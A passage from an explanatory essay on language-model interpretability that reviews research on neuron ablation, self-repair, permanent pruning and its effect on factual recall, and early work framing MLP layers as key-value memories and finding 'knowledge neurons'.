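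The weak neurons could also point against the strong ones, and something like this seems to happen in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in a layer, typically around 50, and measured how much the layer's output changed. They divided the squared error by the variance of the true output, so always guessing the average output would score 1. The pruned layers scored above 1, whereas the random example above would score about 0.03.

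The squared error from pruning can exceed the variance of the full output only if the dropped contributions include a large constant part or cancel some of what the strong neurons add. Random noise unrelated to the strong contributions would add at least as much to the output's variance as to the error. As an example of cancellation, suppose the strong neurons add 10 in some direction and the weak ones add −6. The full output is 4 and the pruned output is 10, so the squared error is 36, more than twice the full output's squared length of 16.

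This kind of error is predictable, and multiplying the pruned output by 0.4 would correct it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a more general correction, a single matrix applied to the pruned output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original predictions than replacing the layer with a transcoder, a separately trained sparse imitation of an MLP layer. But the corrected output was further from the original layer's output than the transcoder's was. Adding more terms to the correction brought the output closer but didn't improve the predictions, so part of what an MLP layer adds to the stream seems to have little effect on the predicted next token.

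Some cancellation between neurons is unavoidable. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons writing to a residual stream of width 2,048, so at least 2,048 linearly independent activation patterns produce contributions that sum to zero. Cancellation doesn't preserve the prediction when an experimenter removes the whole layer, because that removes the strong contributions too.

### The residual stream goes around the layer

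Removing an MLP layer leaves intact everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. For example, if the stream vector has length 100 before the layer and the layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 18, removing the layer removes only the added vector. In a network where each layer's output replaced its input, removing a layer would leave the next one with no input.

*The Hydra Effect* traces this view to a 2016 study of image classifiers by Veit and colleagues, who removed layers from trained residual networks. They concluded that these networks behave like collections of shallower networks, in which layers often don't depend on one another. The language model in *The Hydra Effect* showed some of the same independence. When the researchers removed one attention layer, the contribution of one later attention layer to the answer typically changed a lot, while the other attention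 layers' contributions hardly changed.

This bypass is probably the main reason a model can survive the loss of a whole layer. It also gives information several routes to the output, which helps when an experimenter deletes a fixed set of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

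The bypass explains less of the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations in every layer, so the residual stream passing a given layer already lacks the weak contributions of all earlier layers. It still carries their strong contributions, but only because the experimenters kept them.

### Later layers make up for some of the loss

When one component is removed, later ones can change what they add. Researchers had seen attention heads in GPT-2 small take over from others, and in 2023 McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect more systematically in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they went through every layer, replacing the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at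 the last position, with that layer's output on other prompts. They averaged over 15 replacements to reduce noise.

The experiment compared two effects of removing each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the removal can also influence every later layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output.

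Compensation is the difference between what a layer directly adds to a word's score and how much the score falls when the layer is removed. If a layer adds 2.0 to the score of "baseball" and removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, later layers have made up 1.4, or 70 percent. The study found that compensation was strongest in the middle layers, at about that share. For attention layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation.

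The compensation came from two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer raised the answer's score more than before, like the new heads that give the effect its name. Late MLP layers also often lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had been raising it was removed. At layer 23, this second source accounted for almost all of the compensation. So a good part of the "repair" doesn't require another component to take over the removed layer's function.

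Some developers train models with dropout, which randomly switches off units and might teach a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled out this explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They also found limits to this compensation. Removing early layers did a lot of damage, even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, and very late layers have few layers after them to compensate.

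In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very noisy. On some tokens, later components restored far less than the head had contributed, while on others they restored more, so removing the head improved the prediction.

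Some of the repair had nothing to do with later heads or neurons. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less, and everything else in the stream counts for slightly more. Rushing and Nanda write S for the divisor before the removal and S′ for the divisor after it:

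change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a score of 12, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.27, instead of −0.5, so a 2 percent change in scale makes up almost half of the loss. On average, this effect restored roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication.

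Setting outputs to zero makes the rescaling stronger. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, zero ablation shortened the stream on all of the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributed most, whereas resample ablation did so on 91 percent of those tokens. The Goodfire team also used zeros, so rescaling may have softened the effect of their ablation a little. However, if the weak activations were offsetting the strong ones, removing the weak ones would lengthen the stream and the rescaling would have the opposite effect.

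Other components did the rest of the repair, and a few neurons contributed a surprising amount. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. Most of these helpful neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and now lowered it less. They varied from prompt to prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens.

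Recent work suggests that this kind of counteraction is routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) first compared what successive layers add to the stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For comparison, two unrelated random vectors of width 4,096 usually have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It develops during pretraining, and the MLP layers seem to do most of the correcting.

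Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down to check that each layer was responding to the one before it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this replacement may come from some other mechanism.

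Self-repair is well established after the removal of whole layers or heads, but these studies did not test it on thousands of weak activations at once. It could plausibly help here because a layer's response to a small change in its input is roughly linear. If an ablation introduces an error e along a direction where the next layer responds by adding λe, the stream then contains (1 + λ)e. A λ of −0.2 shrinks the error by a fifth, and a λ of −1 erases it. Patrawala and colleagues found that about 3,000 of the 4,096 λ values for Llama 3.1 8B were negative, so the next layer would shrink errors in most directions. But the Goodfire ablation also switched off the weak neurons in that next layer. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons in the last layer respond to a removal with small changes, and per-token ablation would lose many of those changes.

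### Large outputs that change little

If later layers can reverse a contribution, a neuron may write a lot to the stream and still have little effect on the prediction. Patrawala and colleagues looked at the 50 strongest directions in a layer's output, in cases where the next layer was correcting it. The values of λ clustered around −1, where the next layer removes a direction completely, and 0.5, where it reinforces the direction by half. A neuron that writes strongly along a removed direction can influence only the next layer before its contribution is gone.

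A large contribution can also go to a token that the model won't predict. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer and traced how it completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" so much that this connection hardly affects the probabilities. The model predicts the correct ending, "E", because the direct path, the attention layer and the MLP layer all give it a fairly high score, even though none of them ranks it first on its own.

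The prediction can survive because of the softmax. A token whose score is 10 below the top token's has a probability about 0.005 percent as large. A neuron that adds 3 to its score raises that ratio to only 0.09 percent, a change too small to see in the loss. Adding 3 to the score of a token that trails by only 1 would change the model's answer.

Turner and colleagues then ranked all the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs by their effect on the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70 percent for every input raised the loss by only about 0.01. The experiment removed connections rather than neurons, and the model is tiny, but the result helps explain why a fixed set of parts can be dispensable even when some of them are large.

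Some of the largest MLP outputs carry almost no information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the enormous values that appear in the residual stream at certain tokens to SwiGLU MLP layers. The rescaling step before the next layer then turns the stream at those tokens into a nearly constant vector. Removing these outputs could still do serious damage, because the later layers were trained with that constant in place.

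### The average can hide the failures

The last explanation concerns the average loss rather than any mechanism that preserves individual predictions. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so the average mostly reflects them. *Dmitry's Koan*, a blog post on what counts as explaining a model, points out that an n-gram model, which uses only the last few tokens, recovers most of the loss. A great deal of knowledge could therefore disappear from a model with little change in its average loss.

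An ablation can make a model lose nearly every fact in a text while barely raising its average loss. For example, a model might have an average loss of 1.89 on a text of 10,000 tokens, 100 of which complete a fact. If it gives the correct token a probability of 80 percent at each of those 100, its loss there is 0.22. An ablation that cuts this probability to 2 percent raises the loss there to 3.91. If the other 9,900 predictions stay the same, the average loss rises by 0.01 × 3.69, or 0.037. That is an increase of 2.0 percent, well below the Goodfire figure of 2.9 percent. The same rise spread evenly over all the tokens would make each correct token less than 4 percent less likely.

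Nothing suggests that the Goodfire ablation was that selective, but dilution affects every experiment that relies on average loss, including those that remove whole layers or fixed sets of neurons.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, makes a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders, which are trained to approximate a model's activations. An autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last few tenths of improvement are the hardest to achieve. Bushnaq prefers to ask how much less training compute would have produced an equally poor model. With one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer, a model usually performed only as well as one trained with less than 10 percent of the original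 compute.

Averaging the loss over many tokens dilutes a component's effect most when the component rarely matters. Rushing and Nanda did much of their measurement of self-repair only on the 2 percent of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, because on other tokens they might have been measuring noise. A neuron may be even more specialised. If it is essential for one token in 10,000, and deleting it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.0005.

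## What is lost when neurons are deleted for good?

Per-token ablation keeps a specialised neuron on the tokens where it fires strongly, but permanent pruning removes it everywhere. The average loss may not show the resulting damage, so researchers have to test particular abilities, such as recalling facts or solving maths problems.

### How permanent pruning works

Engineers usually run sample text, called calibration text, through the model and use the activations to score each neuron's importance. They delete the neurons with the lowest scores and test what remains. Often they then retrain the smaller model to repair some of the damage.

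Deleting a SwiGLU neuron means removing its gate vector, up vector and output vector from the layer's three matrices. This makes the layer narrower, so the model takes up less memory.

Many activation-based scores average over the calibration text, so they can underrate a neuron that fires rarely but strongly. A neuron with an activation of 8 on one token in 200 and zero on the rest scores 0.04, which is lower than the score of a neuron that sits at 0.05 on every token and perhaps does nothing useful. Pruning by such a score will delete the first neuron early, even if it helps the model recall a rare name. If that name never appears in the calibration text, the score doesn't reflect the neuron's role in recalling it.

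Other methods score neurons from their weights alone, and the damage from deleting the lowest-scoring neurons depends heavily on the scoring rule. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) compared four such rules on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The most successful rule subtracts the smallest entry from the largest in a neuron's gate vector, does the same for its up vector, and adds the two results. Deleting the 10 percent of neurons that scored lowest under this rule raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.6 to 17.5. With each of the other three rules, deleting 10 percent raised perplexity on a different test, predicting the last word of a passage, by thousands of percent.

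### Pruning models that specialise in maths and code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in maths and two in programming. They first recorded activations on 800 prompts from the model's own speciality, and on 800 prompts each from two unrelated tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. Each neuron's score was

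S = (average on the speciality − average on the other tasks) / standard deviation

where the averages are of the absolute value of the activation. A neuron that averages 0.9 on maths and 0.3 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.4, scores 1.5. One that averages 0.5 on maths and 0.8 elsewhere scores −0.75, so it is an early candidate for deletion although it is fairly active on maths. Siam and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

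They deleted the same share of neurons from every layer, testing shares from 5 to 35 percent. At 10 percent, they deleted 1,920 of the 18,944 neurons in each layer of a 7B model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Neurons deleted | 7B maths | 1.5B maths | 7B code | 1.5B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
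| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| 35%, then retrained | 73.8 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 31.1 |

Three of the four models lost accuracy slowly until 15 to 20 percent of their neurons had been deleted, and faster after that. The small coding model lost 15 points of accuracy from the first 5 percent. The larger models lost less accuracy, and larger models can also do without a larger share of their neurons on each token.

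Pruned models also had trouble ending their answers. With 30 percent of its neurons removed, the 7B maths model ended 99.7 percent of its answers in endless repetition. Even so, 69 percent of the answers were correct, because the model had usually reached the solution before it began repeating itself.

Retraining recovered a good part of the lost performance, but the surviving weights may have relearned what the deleted neurons used to do, so the recovery doesn't show that those neurons were redundant. The maths models were retrained on about 7,500 problems from the same collection as the test, and the retraining adjusted attention layers as well as MLP layers. A few thousand examples can teach a skill, but retraining should restore a lost fact only if the new text contains it. For example, a model that has lost the birthplace of a minor poet can't work it out from the birthplaces of other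 poets.

Siam and colleagues also reversed the procedure, deleting the neurons with the *highest* scores. Deleting about 5 percent of neurons reduced accuracy on the speciality close to zero, and deleting about 10 percent reduced it to zero, while performance on conversation and passage questions stayed relatively stable. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons instead damaged the unrelated tasks most. Together, these results are good evidence that some neurons matter much more for one kind of task than another.

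The paper goes further and concludes that critical information about the task is concentrated in a small part of the network, which is harder to accept. Ten percent of the neurons in the 7B model is more than 50,000, and these are the ones that respond most to maths in particular, so deleting them probably removes much of what the MLP layers contribute on a maths problem. The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to do maths, but they could be storing methods of calculation or passing on results computed elsewhere in the model.

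### Deleting for good compared with switching off per token

No study here tested both per-token switching and permanent deletion on the same model, so the comparison is rough. The dense Gemma 3 models can run with 62 to 78 percent of their neurons switched off on each token, with a 2.9 percent rise in loss. When Martra permanently deleted 10 percent of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.26 to 11.88, an 11 percent rise in loss. For Llama-3.2-1B, loss rose 17 percent. The smallest Gemma model has less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B, yet it can have six times the share of neurons that Martra deleted switched off per token, with a quarter of the rise in loss.

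Some of the gap comes from Martra's rule, which isn't based on what the neurons do on real text, and a better rule would do less damage. But some gap should remain with any rule. Gemma 3 27B needs about 286,000 neurons on each token, so deleting a random tenth of all its neurons would remove about 28,600 of the ones it needs each time. Deleting neurons that are seldom needed would lower that number, but not to near zero unless many neurons are almost never needed.

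Engineers can remove more of a model if they delete single weights instead of whole neurons. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed weights from attention and MLP layers with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output on calibration text as close as possible to the original. Removing half the weights of OPT-30B raised its loss by only about 2 percent. Removing only 40 percent of LLaMA-13B's weights raised its loss by about 4 percent. A neuron in a SwiGLU layer has thousands of weights, and deleting it removes the important ones along with the rest.

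### Damaging one ability and sparing another

Two years before the study of maths and coding models, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used pruning to do damage on purpose. They wanted a cheap way to remove a dangerous skill from a model, and chose programming as a harmless stand-in. Their score compares a neuron's average absolute activation on text the model should forget with its average on text it should still handle well:

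score = average on code / (average on general text + a tiny constant)

They deleted the neurons with the highest scores. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores 6, so it is deleted before one that averages 2.0 on code and 1.0 on general text, which scores 2. The second neuron is more active on code, but deleting it would also do more harm to the model's performance on other text.

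Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2 percent of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other parts of a model can take over from deleted ones. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code fell by about 35 percent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 percent, and by about 80 percent when it had fallen by 20 percent. Perplexity doubled on general text when it rose 64-fold on code. The deletions were selective, but a doubling of perplexity is serious damage to a language model.

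Similar kinds of text were also harder to separate. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. A single fact, such as the capital of France, would presumably be even harder to separate from a similar one, such as the capital of Belgium.

The same study compared MLP neurons with single dimensions inside the attention heads. Each figure is the largest gap, in percentage points, that Pochinkov and Schoots achieved between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

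| Model | MLP neurons | Attention dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

MLP neurons were more specialised in three of the four models and about equally specialised in Pythia, the only one trained without dropout. This surprised the researchers, who had expected dropout to spread abilities out and make them harder to separate. With only four models, other differences between them could explain the result just as well.

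### A handful of units that can break a model

In the studies so far, models get worse gradually. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, instead looked for the smallest set of units whose removal would make a model collapse. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked all units by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top-ranked units to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Because the units stay at zero for every input, this has the same effect as deleting them.

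In 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, it took between 3 and 45 units. The perplexities below are for Wikipedia text.

| Model | Units disabled | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
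| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

A model that chose at random among Gemma's 256,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 256,000. The damaged Gemma's perplexity is far higher, so it must be giving high probabilities to wrong tokens.

These results are real, but most of the units aren't neurons in the sense used here. Most are in the output of the MLP layer's last matrix and are apparently single coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Every neuron in the layer contributes to each coordinate. The paper's claim that 3 neurons out of 1.1 billion can disable Qwen2.5-72B also counts much more than MLP neurons, of which the model has about 2.4 million (80 layers of 29,568).

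Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested output coordinates and true neurons separately in two 7B models that describe images. Making LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse took switching off four output coordinates or five true neurons. The language part of that model has 352,256 neurons, and the five were always the same, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32 (counting from zero). Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

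The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing many more neurons, between 1,200 and 10,600 depending on what the images showed. Lu and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. However, they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation strength alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation strength multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss. The second method may have given a low rank to a few critical neurons that the first would have put near the top. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal causes collapse.

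What do these few units do? Qin and colleagues ran a test that gives a strong hint. Instead of setting the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to zero, they multiplied their activations by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Halving the activations hardly matters, and reversing their sign does far less harm than removing them. If the units carried detailed information about the text, reversing them would probably do at least as much harm as removing them. It seems to matter mainly that these activations are large. That fits the enormous, nearly constant values that SwiGLU layers write at certain tokens, which later layers depend on. Neither study of collapse tested this explanation directly.

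It also explains why a model can be so fragile and still work without most of its neurons on each token. An experiment that keeps the strongest activations always keeps the enormous ones.

This kind of collapse gives no evidence about where facts are stored. Before the damage, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered a question about the capital of France with "Paris". With three units disabled, it produced a row of backslashes. It produced the same backslashes when asked for 2 + 2, so its failure on the first question doesn't show that the three units store the fact. Three damaged models of about 70 billion parameters each scored zero on seven benchmarks, which covered factual questions, maths, code and following instructions, among other things.

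### Does factual recall fail first?

When pruning is gradual, abilities fail at different rates. Jin and colleagues designed their study to separate facts that a model learned in training from information in the prompt. They asked trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. They also used passages that contradicted the true answer, so that a model could score only by relying on the prompt. The last group of tasks required the model to work out a classification rule from 32 numerical examples, which takes no knowledge of the world.

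The table shows what share of the weights SparseGPT could remove, in steps of 10 percent, before accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value. The figures are averages over two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions without a passage (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Questions from web searches without a passage (WebQuestions) | 40% |
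| Trivia questions with a passage | 50% |
| Google search questions with a passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the true answer | 70% |
| Classification rules learned from examples | 60–70% |

As weights are removed, recall clearly fails before the ability to use the prompt. General prediction lies somewhere in between, though this placement is only approximate because accuracy and loss are measured on different scales. Trivia accuracy dropped noticeably once more than 30 percent of the weights were gone. At 30 percent, the loss of the four models had risen by between 0.4 and 1.9 percent. At 60 percent, the models could still learn simple classification rules almost as well as before, but LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen from 6.6 to 10.0, a 22 percent increase in loss.

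Recall also suffered first when Jin and colleagues used a simpler pruning method, and again with Pythia models, though the gaps were smaller. With Pythia, they could remove 20 percent of the weights before recall suffered and 50 percent before rule learning did. Unpruned models of different sizes showed the same pattern. OPT-13B was noticeably worse at trivia than OPT-30B, but a model with only 6.7 billion parameters was almost as good as OPT-30B when given the passage to read.

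Small models that nobody has pruned show the same weakness, so the choice of calibration text can't fully explain it. Calibration text contains few rare facts, and pruning methods may well remove the weights that hold them as a result. Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more parameters to store more separate facts, whereas one small mechanism could support many kinds of learning from the prompt.

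They also pruned the attention layers and the MLP layers of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60 percent of the MLP weights reduced trivia accuracy by 14 percent more than removing 60 percent of the attention weights did. On the classification task, the two did about equal damage. These results, often read as support for the idea that facts are in the MLP layers, are modest evidence from one model. LLaMA-13B has twice as many MLP weights as attention weights, so pruning the MLP layers removed twice as many weights and would hurt recall more even if facts were spread evenly over all of them. But the equal damage on the classification task suggests that the number of weights removed doesn't fully explain the difference in recall.

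Jin and colleagues removed single weights, whereas Martra deleted whole neurons, and only from the MLP layers. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-3B. MMLU tests school and university knowledge, HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the first two and 50 percent on PIQA.

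| Neurons deleted | Rise in loss | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.1 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 77.5 |
| 10% | 11% | 43.3 | 14.2 | 68.5 | 75.1 |
| 20% | 24% | 29.1 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 73.1 |
| 30% | 42% | 23.1 | 3.6 | 52.3 | 68.1 |

Knowledge questions failed early here too. With a fifth of its neurons deleted, the model was close to guessing on MMLU but still picked the right continuation most of the time. Its margin over chance fell by 87 percent on MMLU, 25 percent on HellaSwag and 16 percent on PIQA.

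Martra describes the pattern as a split between fragile knowledge and robust skills. The rule deletes neurons with small weights first, and Martra suggests that these neurons mostly store and retrieve facts. There are several reasons to doubt that suggestion.

Maths scores fell as fast as knowledge scores, although GSM8K problems depend more on calculation than on facts. Small errors also add up over a solution, as they can under per-token ablation. If a problem takes five steps, the success rate per step only has to drop from 77 to 68 percent for the overall score to fall from 26.8 to 14.2 percent. Scores on tests that compound small errors will fall sharply wherever the damage is.

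A test's format can also lower a pruned model's score even if the model hasn't lost the knowledge. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall anything. Accuracy still fell from 72.9 to 50.5 percent with 10 percent of the neurons deleted, and to 39.7 percent with 20 percent deleted. About 62 percent of the right answers are "yes", so a model that nearly always answered "no" would score roughly 39.7 percent. MMLU requires the model to pick a letter from A to D, and a pruned model may still know the answers but have lost some of its ability to match them to letters. Jin and colleagues' trivia questions avoid this problem because the model has to write out the answer.

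Most of the robust skills had little room to get worse. Before pruning, the 3B model followed instructions correctly in only 9.4 percent of cases. Deleting 10 percent of its neurons raised this to 13.1 percent. Martra also pruned a 1B model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Deleting 40 percent of its neurons lowered its score from 36.4 to 14.6 percent, so the improvement didn't carry over to a model that was better at the task. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, both base models started at about the level of guessing. A truthfulness score also rose, but Martra attributes this mainly to the test rewarding models for being less sure of their answers.

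The choice of neurons may matter more than any of this. When Siam and colleagues deleted 10 percent of the neurons in a 7B maths model, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 94.5 to 92.2 percent, whereas Llama-3.2-3B lost almost half of its correct answers when the same share was deleted. The maths model was larger and much better to begin with, but Siam and colleagues had also used maths problems to decide which neurons to keep. Scoring neurons on trivia questions might protect recall in the same way, so that maths declined first, but neither study tried this.

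Removing whole layers may change the order again. Martra cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that removing even a few layers made long chains of reasoning collapse, and that retraining could not repair this.

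## Why did researchers conclude that facts are stored in MLP layers?

Martra's suggestion that the deleted neurons mostly store facts draws on an older idea, which three groups of researchers built the case for between 2020 and 2022. The first found patterns of text that activate particular neurons, the second found neurons that raise the probability of particular facts, and the third changed facts in a model by rewriting one matrix in one MLP layer. The main experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the models had SwiGLU neurons.

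### The MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, started from a resemblance between two formulas. An MLP layer adds up its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by an activation aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ). An older design called a neural memory holds pairs of vectors called keys and values. It compares its input x with every key and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match:

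memory(x) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(x · kᵢ)

If we call a neuron's input vector its key and its output vector its value, the formulas for an MLP layer and a key-value memory differ only in how they turn the match between an input and a key into a weight. The memory's weights have to add up to one, whereas a neuron's activation doesn't depend on the other neurons.

Attention has the same form, except that its keys and values come from the prompt. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) used this similarity to replace a transformer's MLP layers with learned key-value pairs in each attention layer. These pairs are the same for every prompt, and using as many of them as the MLP layer had neurons keeps the number of parameters unchanged.

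The resemblance holds for any MLP layer, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence of what a trained layer stores. To find out, Geva and colleagues examined a 247-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and, for each neuron, found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

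They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers more of them concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer activated most strongly on text about television shows.

Geva and colleagues then checked whether the values fit the keys. To find the token that each neuron promotes most, they multiplied the neuron's output vector by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score tokens. They compared this token with the one that came next in the neuron's strongest example. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each", and one of its strongest examples is a sentence that begins "But when bees and wasps resemble" and continues with "each".

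Such matches were rare. Almost no neurons in layers 1 to 10 had one. The share rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is low but thousands of times the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The test is strict because it compares one token with one example. When the researchers took the 100 output vectors with the most confident predictions and checked 50 examples for each, 46 of the vectors had at least one match.

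Predictions rarely came from a single neuron. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token for any of its neurons. In the other cases, the top token was often a common word such as "the" or "of".

The evidence is a correlation between what activates a neuron and what the neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues didn't switch any neurons off. They also didn't test any facts, and a model can learn that "each" often follows "resemble" without learning the capital of Azerbaijan.

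### Neurons that raise the probability of a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to close that gap in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used BERT-base, an early Google model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. BERT fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, so they gave it prompts such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___" and scored every neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer, "Baku".

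The score comes from a method called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to find out which parts of an input are responsible for a network's output. For a neuron whose activation on the prompt is A, the score is

Attr = A × ∫₀¹ P′(αA) dα

Here P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter fixes this neuron's activation at a, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral averages the slope as the activation rises from zero to its real value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

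A simpler method would use only the slope at the real activation, but that can give a badly wrong score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2. Raising it from 0 to 1 lifts the probability of "Baku" from 20 to 60 percent, and raising it further to 2 changes nothing. The slope at 2 is zero, so the simpler method gives the neuron a score of zero. Over the whole path, the slope averages 0.2, because it is 0.4 for the first half and zero for the second. Multiplying that average by the activation gives a score of 0.4.

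That is also the difference between the probability with the neuron (60 percent) and without it (20 percent). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that scores of this kind add up to the change in output between the start and the end of the path. If only one neuron changes along the path, its score is the entire change. So the formula, as Dai and colleagues write it, gives the same result as zero ablation of one neuron at a time, measured on the probability of the right answer. It also shares a weakness of that method. If either of two neurons could supply "Baku" alone, removing one would change little, so both would get low scores.

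A neuron can also score highly because of the wording of a prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used a collection of facts with several phrasings for each relation, such as "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". They kept 34 relations with at least four phrasings and sampled 50 facts for each. The filter has two steps:

1. For each phrasing, keep the neurons that score more than 0.3 times as much as the best neuron.
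2. Keep only the neurons that pass the first step in more than half of the phrasings.

With eight phrasings, a fact's knowledge neurons are those that pass in at least five. There were about six per fact, or one in every 6,000 neurons in the model.

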